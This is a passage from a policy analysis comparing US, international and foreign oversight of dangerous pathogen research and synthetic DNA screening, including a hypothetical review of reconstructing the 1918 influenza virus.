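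It is also unclear how much a project's benefits count. The policy presents DGOF research as work that nobody should do under any circumstances, yet a footnote to the definition says that reviewers should weigh the potential benefit of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the potential harm. A sufficiently useful experiment might therefore not be DGOF research if that weighing is part of the definition, but the footnote has little effect if it isn't.

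### From attestation to review

A scientist who wants federal money for life sciences research goes through up to five stages:

1. The principal investigator decides whether the proposal meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the university certifies the application.
2. If the work may meet a definition, the investigator and a university committee complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest.
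3. The funding agency checks the proposal and looks for risks that the university missed. If it is considering funding potential DGOF research, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, including changes to the experiment that would keep it from becoming DGOF research.
4. A single independent review body for the whole government studies these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. Agencies can request a faster review for an emergency or a project critical to national security.
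5. If the agency funds the work, the university committee checks at least once a year that the scientists are following the plan.

These duties continue after the award. If a project unexpectedly begins to look like DGOF research, the investigator must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. This rule would have applied to the mousepox team if it had held a US grant. WHO's checklist for research institutions does not include such a reporting requirement.

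Enforcement begins with scientists' own statements about whether their projects raise concern. Each year, the review body "may" randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which investigators state that a project raises no concern, but it could audit none and still comply. Scientists and institutions that violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The same penalties can apply to those who fail to recognise an unanticipated case. Institutions must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which could expose them to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

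The review body is probably the policy's biggest improvement. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that funders would no longer be able to grade their own homework, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. Still, the funding agencies set up the body, government officials will sit on it, and it sends its recommendation back to the agency for a decision. It will at least publish its members' names and an annual report. Lipsitch had criticised the 2024 policy for giving the public too little detail about risky projects.

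### Foreign, private and computational research

The restrictions on foreign research are broader than the rest of the policy. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The policy defines life sciences so broadly that this ban would stop a harmless study of crop yields as well as work on a dangerous virus. This part of the policy is list-based because it depends on the place or partner rather than the likely consequences, although the government describes the whole policy as risk-based. For research in other foreign countries, agencies must assess the threat and check that the foreign institution meets US standards of biosafety and biosecurity.

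The policy has little control over privately funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must examine all its research, including privately funded projects, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main federal funder each year. The policy "strongly" encourages the university to stop DGOF work but does not require it to. A company with no federal funding does not have to report, though the government warns that ignoring the rules may count against it if it later applies for funding. The policy states that a full ban would need legislation. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 also concern federal money. They would create an independent board to review funding for high-risk research, according to the GAO, the congressional audit office.

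Purely computational work is mostly exempt as well. A scientist may use software to design a new pathogen without breaching the funding ban, unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. This distinction is practical because laboratories are easier to oversee than computers, but it fits badly with the idea that information alone can cause serious harm. For now, a government group will monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

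### The missed or unannounced deadlines

Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance and publish the list of foreign entities of concern. Some accounts count from the release on 28 July, which makes each date eight days later. By early December, when both deadlines had passed on either count, neither the body's membership nor the guidance appeared to be public, although agencies may have made progress without announcing it. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and appoint contact officials.

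The policy also sets conflicting deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one section and 180 in another. An agency could therefore argue that it has until January, when universities are supposed to have their procedures ready.

Any delay prolongs the pause on projects suspended in 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that they will stay paused until agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused in early September. NIH has also drafted a separate policy that would extend its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, and took comments on it until 19 October, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

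### Should oversight start from a list?

Like WHO, which worries that lists go out of date, the US government now favours risk-based oversight. An editorial from VOA, the US state broadcaster, describes the government's approach as focusing on consequences "rather than a limited list of pathogens". A laboratory that made a bat coronavirus more infectious in 2013 would have been outside the DURC policy, which covered only listed agents, however dangerous the result. A list also gives scientists a reason to work with a close relative of a listed pathogen, which may be just as risky.

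The government's argument that the policy adds clarity is weaker. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, says the policy replaces "complex and subjective" rules with "a single, clear standard". One policy is simpler to find than several, but "significant negative societal consequences" is a more subjective test than whether a virus is on a list.

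Lipsitch's criticism is especially useful because he has long wanted stricter controls. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he cautiously supported the 2025 order. But in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, an extract from *Science*, he says officials could implement the 2026 policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

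Both faults could occur at once. A confident investigator can decide that an experiment carries no substantial risk, and that decision may go unquestioned outside the university unless the agency spots the problem or an audit happens to select the proposal. A cautious investigator, facing the possible loss of five years' funding, may report harmless work or avoid it altogether, so the policy would burden conscientious scientists more than reckless ones.

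Other critics worry mainly that the policy is too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes it is intended to discourage all research on infectious disease. She also points out that scientists often do experiments because they can't predict the results. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) argues that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

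In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. A fairly good answer is that agencies previously judged projects they wanted to fund. Vangie Dennis, who runs a surgical care consultancy, was more favourable and stressed the value of careful oversight and transparency.

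The best evidence on vague wording comes from the 2025 suspensions. NIH's leaders asked staff at its infectious disease institute for projects that might fall under the executive order's definition. The staff shortened the list to those they judged did meet it, but NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, then ordered them to submit the full list. In its own account, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate. Officials within one agency therefore disagreed about how to apply the definition, though they disagreed partly over whether staff should make that judgement at all.

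NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Huxiu reported that some suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. In a July 2025 letter, scientific groups led by ASM objected that the paused research already received close scrutiny.

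These figures show how officials applied the 2025 order, not the 2026 policy, which defines "potential" somewhat more narrowly. The suspensions were meant to be temporary, and suspending projects broadly at first is defensible if a quick review follows. More than a year later, that review has apparently not happened. On this evidence, the risk of overreach is real. It is also reasonable to predict that oversight will be too lax, but no one has yet audited an attestation under the new rules.

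A government can combine the two approaches. The 2024 policy used a list of agents to make clear when scientists had to ask, and a test of consequences to catch dangerous pandemic research outside the list. The missing agency guidance could restore some of that certainty with worked examples showing, for instance, whether the ban covers routine studies of how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to drugs.

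### Canada, Germany and China

Canada regulates through a statute, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009. Work with listed toxins or most disease-causing human pathogens requires a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada or an exemption. The law applies regardless of funding source, so it covers a privately funded start-up as well as a university. Inspectors can visit, and offenders can face fines or prison, whereas a US laboratory that breaks the 2026 policy mainly risks losing its grants.

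Canadian law sorts pathogens into risk groups according to the harm they can do. Its schedules give examples, but a pathogen that meets a group's definition can be covered even if it is not listed. This approach avoids some of the weakness of the old US list and gives laboratories more certainty than the new US test. People with access to the most security-sensitive agents need a security clearance.

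Canada does not ban gain-of-function research as a category. To get a research licence, institutions must submit a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks, and the government asks them in its guidance to consider dual-use potential. The institution therefore largely decides whether a particular experiment goes ahead. Canada's law covers human pathogens, so the original mousepox work would probably have fallen under separate rules on animal disease, if it needed permission at all. The law applies to more laboratories than the US policy but is less specific about which experiments should not happen.

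Germany has laws on infectious disease and genetic engineering but leaves the question of misuse mainly to scientists. The German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, issued joint recommendations in 2014 and then set up a committee to promote them. Universities and institutes have created local ethics committees for "security-relevant research", a term that covers every discipline. These committees use no list of agents, and their role is generally advisory. This flexibility suits a country whose constitution protects freedom of research, but a scientist who never consults a committee may escape review. The German Ethics Council, which advises the government, recommended binding legal rules on dual-use research of concern in 2014, but parliament did not enact them.

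China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, gives the state much more control. It divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk by its potential harm to public health, agriculture and the environment. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high- or medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. As in Canada, the rules also cover privately funded work. Ministries set the criteria for each level and publish catalogues of activities, so the system combines a judgement about consequences with lists that officials can revise.

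## Overlaps, gaps and coordination between the instruments

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) works on the supply of synthetic DNA, which many laboratories order from commercial companies. It does not review research. A supplier that checks its orders can refuse to send part of a dangerous virus to an unknown customer, whether or not anyone has reviewed the customer's experiment.

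### IBBIS and its screening tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, launched IBBIS in February 2024 as an independent organisation with headquarters in Geneva. Margaret Hamburg, Jaime Yassif, Hayley Severance and Alta Charo made the case for it in *Science & Diplomacy*, according to NTI's *New International Biosecurity Organization Launched to Safeguard Bioscience*. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science* names Piers Millett as executive director. He previously worked for the BWC's support unit.

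Little public information is available on IBBIS's governance and funding. Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is machine-written, describes IBBIS as a Swiss non-profit foundation with about ten staff that started with $3 million from the charity Founders Pledge. IBBIS has no legal authority over DNA suppliers, so it depends on them to use what it produces voluntarily.

Its main product is the Common Mechanism, free and open-source screening software that came out in 2024. In outline, screening has three parts:

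1. Sequence check: software compares the order with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins, and flags a match.
2. Customer check: the supplier confirms who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.
3. Follow-up: staff look into a flagged order, then fill it, refuse it or report it, and keep a record.

The software helps mainly with the first part. Vaccine developers also order sequences that get flagged, so a flag does not by itself imply wrongdoing, and much depends on how well the supplier's staff do the rest. IBBIS also helps companies apply ISO 20688-2, an international standard for synthetic genes that covers screening.

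There appears to be no public list of the companies that use the software. Anyone can download it without telling IBBIS, so even IBBIS may not know who uses it. Free software is probably most useful to small suppliers that could not otherwise afford to screen, but nobody has published evidence that they have adopted it.

### The US rules on DNA orders

Companies began screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids before governments required it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed how someone could misuse gene synthesis. They describe a series of reactive steps by companies and the US federal government since then. Federal guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, recommended that suppliers verify everyone who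 receives a sequence of concern (DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) and that all parties keep records of the transfer.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main duties. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. To qualify, a supplier must:

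- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

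The previous US framework already made screened purchases a condition of federal funding, according to the ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report of a *Science* article, therefore overstates the change a little by calling the new rules the first mandatory version of a voluntary practice. The 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied, whereas NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the suppliers. Grantees who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

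The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it will apply in full from October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that verified screening was real progress, but that NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

The policy's main limit is that it covers only people who take federal research money. Its text "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism to enforce this. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do.

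This helps explain why DNA manufacturers have asked for regulation. In June 2026, several of their leaders and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Congress has two bipartisan bills before it, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that the House bill was introduced on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants sponsors to merge the two into a law covering every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to US or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules. NTI is aiming for the next Congress because unfinished bills lapse when this one ends on 3 January 2027.

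### The instruments side by side

The US select agent rules require anyone who holds certain listed pathogens or toxins to register with the federal government. These rules predate the July 2026 research policy, which leaves them in force.

| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds | Trigger | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Treaty | States parties | Hostile purpose, or types and quantities with no peaceful justification | Other states; no inspectors | Consultation, or complaint to the Security Council |
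| WHO framework | None | Nobody | Possible harm from accident or misuse | The users themselves | Nothing |
| Tianjin Guidelines | None unless an institution adopts them | Nobody directly | Biosecurity concerns at any stage of research | The adopting institution | Whatever its own code provides |
| US research policy (July 2026) | Funding condition | Federal grantees and agencies | Seven listed outcomes plus serious societal harm | Investigator, university, agency, review body | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |
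| US DNA screening policy (November 2026) | Funding condition | Federal grantees; suppliers that want their business | Purchase of synthetic DNA, RNA or a benchtop machine | Suppliers and NIST | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |
| US select agent rules | Federal regulation | Anyone in the US who holds a listed agent | The list | Federal inspectors | Loss of registration, fines or prison |
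| Canada's pathogen law | Statute | Anyone who works with covered pathogens or toxins | The pathogen's risk group, or a listed toxin | Federal inspectors | Fines or prison |
| IBBIS tools | None | Nobody | A DNA order | The supplier | Nothing |

Of these, only the select agent rules and Canada's law bind a private laboratory directly. Whether they apply depends first on the pathogen, rather than on the type of experiment.

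### A test case: the 1918 influenza virus

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. In 2005, American scientists reported that they had reconstructed the virus in a high-containment government laboratory to learn why it had been so lethal. A federal biosecurity board reviewed the work and supported publishing it.

The project is one of WHO's three case studies. In the foreword to the WHO framework, Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, listed reconstructing extinct pathogens among the risks that the life sciences create.

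Suppose an American university applied today for a federal grant to reconstruct the 1918 virus. The July 2026 policy bars funding for "generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct biological agent" if serious societal harm could follow, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives the 1918 virus as an example of what the policy prohibits. Reviewers would not need to estimate how likely the project was to produce such an agent, because that would be its aim.

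The applicants could still argue that modern vaccines, antiviral drugs and immunity to related strains would limit an outbreak, though few reviewers would rely on that for a virus with this history. They could also argue that the virus is no longer extinct, because laboratories have held it since 2005 and the U.S. Government policy does not define "extinct". But by similar reasoning smallpox would not count as eradicated, because two official repositories still hold it, and the drafters can hardly have meant that. The agency would almost certainly refuse the grant.

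None of the international instruments would produce this result. The reconstruction is lawful under the BWC if its purpose is peaceful and the quantities fit that purpose. The university could work through WHO's checklist and would still decide for itself whether to proceed. It might well decide against the project, because the 2005 work has already supplied much of the benefit. Scientists who followed the Tianjin Guidelines would consider the risks throughout and think carefully before publishing.

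DNA screening would probably not stop the project either. Screening should flag the order, and the supplier would then check the customer. A well-known university with a registered laboratory would likely pass, because the check establishes who wants the DNA and whether they have a legitimate use for it. The supplier has no duty to judge whether the experiment is worth the risk.

If a private foundation paid instead, a university with other federal life sciences money would have to report the project but could go ahead. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, Baer (2026) counts the policy's institution-wide reach among its most consequential features.

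A company with no federal funding would not have to report the project, and the new DNA rules would not cover its purchases. It would still have to comply with the select agent rules, which have listed the reconstructed 1918 virus since 2005. It would have to register, put its staff through government security checks and accept inspections. These requirements make theft and accidents less likely, but they do not generally require anyone to judge whether the project should go ahead. In Canada, the company would need a licence regardless of who funded the project.

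The BWC, the WHO framework and the Tianjin Guidelines apply regardless of who funds the research, and only the US funding rule depends on the funding source. The US government would refuse to fund the reconstruction but would allow a registered company to do it, although the virus would be equally dangerous in either laboratory.

### What falls between the instruments

**Privately funded work.** The US government has recognised this gap for some time. Executive Order 14292 required, by 1 November 2025, a strategy for dangerous research that receives no federal funding. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* cites this requirement in arguing for legislation. The July 2026 policy contains no such strategy and says only that a working group will explore further measures, which may include new laws or regulations.

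Canada's law comes closest to filling the gap because it applies regardless of who funds the work. In the United States, the two screening bills would cover a private laboratory's DNA orders but not its choice of experiment. Funders could influence that choice early. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* is a voluntary commitment for public and private funders to consider biosecurity in their decisions, but the funders most likely to join are those that already take the risk seriously.

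NTI, citing the Global Health Security Index, reported that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research. The figure is several years old, but no source suggests that most countries have since passed laws. The WHO framework suits countries without oversight best because WHO wrote it partly for governments that have no existing rules. Resolution 1540 binds all of these countries but does little about risky research done for legitimate purposes.

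US funding may help spread safeguards abroad, since US grants to foreign laboratories come with US safety and security standards. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US market-access rules could similarly spread DNA synthesis screening without a treaty, while the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand pursue their own efforts. This seems plausible for suppliers that sell to US customers, but the rules would have little effect on other suppliers and would not give any country a system for reviewing experiments.

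**Computational design.** The US funding ban exempts most purely computational work, although the government knew the risk. The administration's AI Action Plan warned in 2025 that AI could help malicious actors synthesise harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov.

DNA screening comes closest to covering computational work, because a design must be made into physical DNA or RNA before it can infect anyone. How well screening works will depend on the tools, and NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test them against AI-designed sequences. Screening does not stop people from sharing a design as information, and the other instruments offer only general advice on that.

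The instruments lack a common definition and a shared standard for weighing risk. For example, the status of the 1918 influenza virus depends on the holder's purpose under the BWC, on the likely consequences under US research policy, and on the pathogen's risk group in Canada. One government could therefore license a joint project that another refuses to fund.

There is still no international standard for weighing risks against benefits, and the WHO framework is the nearest thing to a shared vocabulary. The new US review body could contribute more in practice, because it has to write criteria and report every year on its recommendations. If it publishes its reasoning, reviewers elsewhere could compare its decisions with their own.

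Standards for screening DNA orders are further along. ISO has already published one, and NIST is due to write detailed requirements. Screening is also a narrower task. Experts can largely use technical means to settle whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen, whereas deciding whether knowledge is worth a risk to the public also involves values.

### How far the instruments are coordinated

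Much of the coordination comes from individuals who worked on more than one text. The WHO framework's acknowledgements list Daniel Feakes of the BWC's support unit and Peter McGrath of the InterAcademy Partnership in the working group on education and awareness. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was rapporteur for the group on tools. Her centre and the InterAcademy Partnership were two of the three organisations behind the Tianjin Guidelines.

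This overlap probably explains why the two texts are so compatible. It may also explain why they share the weakness of leaving the decision to stop an experiment to the scientists and their institution.

Formal links are fewer. The Johns Hopkins centre was a WHO collaborating centre when it helped with the drafting. WHO's 2026 questions and answers recommend the Tianjin Guidelines as an example of a code of ethics, and state that using the framework in biodefence can support the BWC, its confidence-building measures and Resolution 1540. But no procedure connects the instruments. For example, a defence laboratory that completes WHO's checklist does not add anything to its country's annual BWC return by doing so. In February 2026, BWC delegations could not agree whether to name WHO as a possible partner of their planned scientific mechanism.

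The US research policy mentions neither the WHO framework nor the Tianjin Guidelines. Its one link to the BWC is its definition of a biological agent, most of which comes from the US statute that implements the treaty.

The United States also left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. This did not change the legal obligations of American laboratories, which never had to follow the WHO framework, and the United States remains a party to the BWC. Members of WHO's advisory group serve in a personal capacity, so American experts can still take part. WHO has lost a major contributor, but there is no public account of how this has affected its work on dual-use research.

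By leaving WHO, the United States gave up an obvious place to press other health ministries for the "global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research that its July 2026 policy calls for. A WHO committee also reviews proposals to work with live smallpox virus at the two repositories, one of which is in the United States. No other international body comes as close to approving individual experiments, and it is unclear how the arrangement will work with a government outside WHO.

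Some overlap between partial instruments is useful. Someone trying to obtain a pathogen for an attack may face a supplier's customer check, a locked and inspected laboratory, and criminal laws that states passed under the BWC. These controls operate separately, so one can work when another fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), however, calls the US system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

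The 1918 case suggests that the overlap protects better against thieves and impostors than against a legitimate laboratory that chooses an ill-advised experiment. The DNA supplier can assume that the laboratory has reviewed the project, and the laboratory can treat its federal registration as evidence that the work is acceptable. The inspectors are responsible for security and safety, not for the choice of experiment. In the privately funded version, even if all of them did their jobs properly, the company could rebuild the virus without anyone outside the company having decided that the work should be done.
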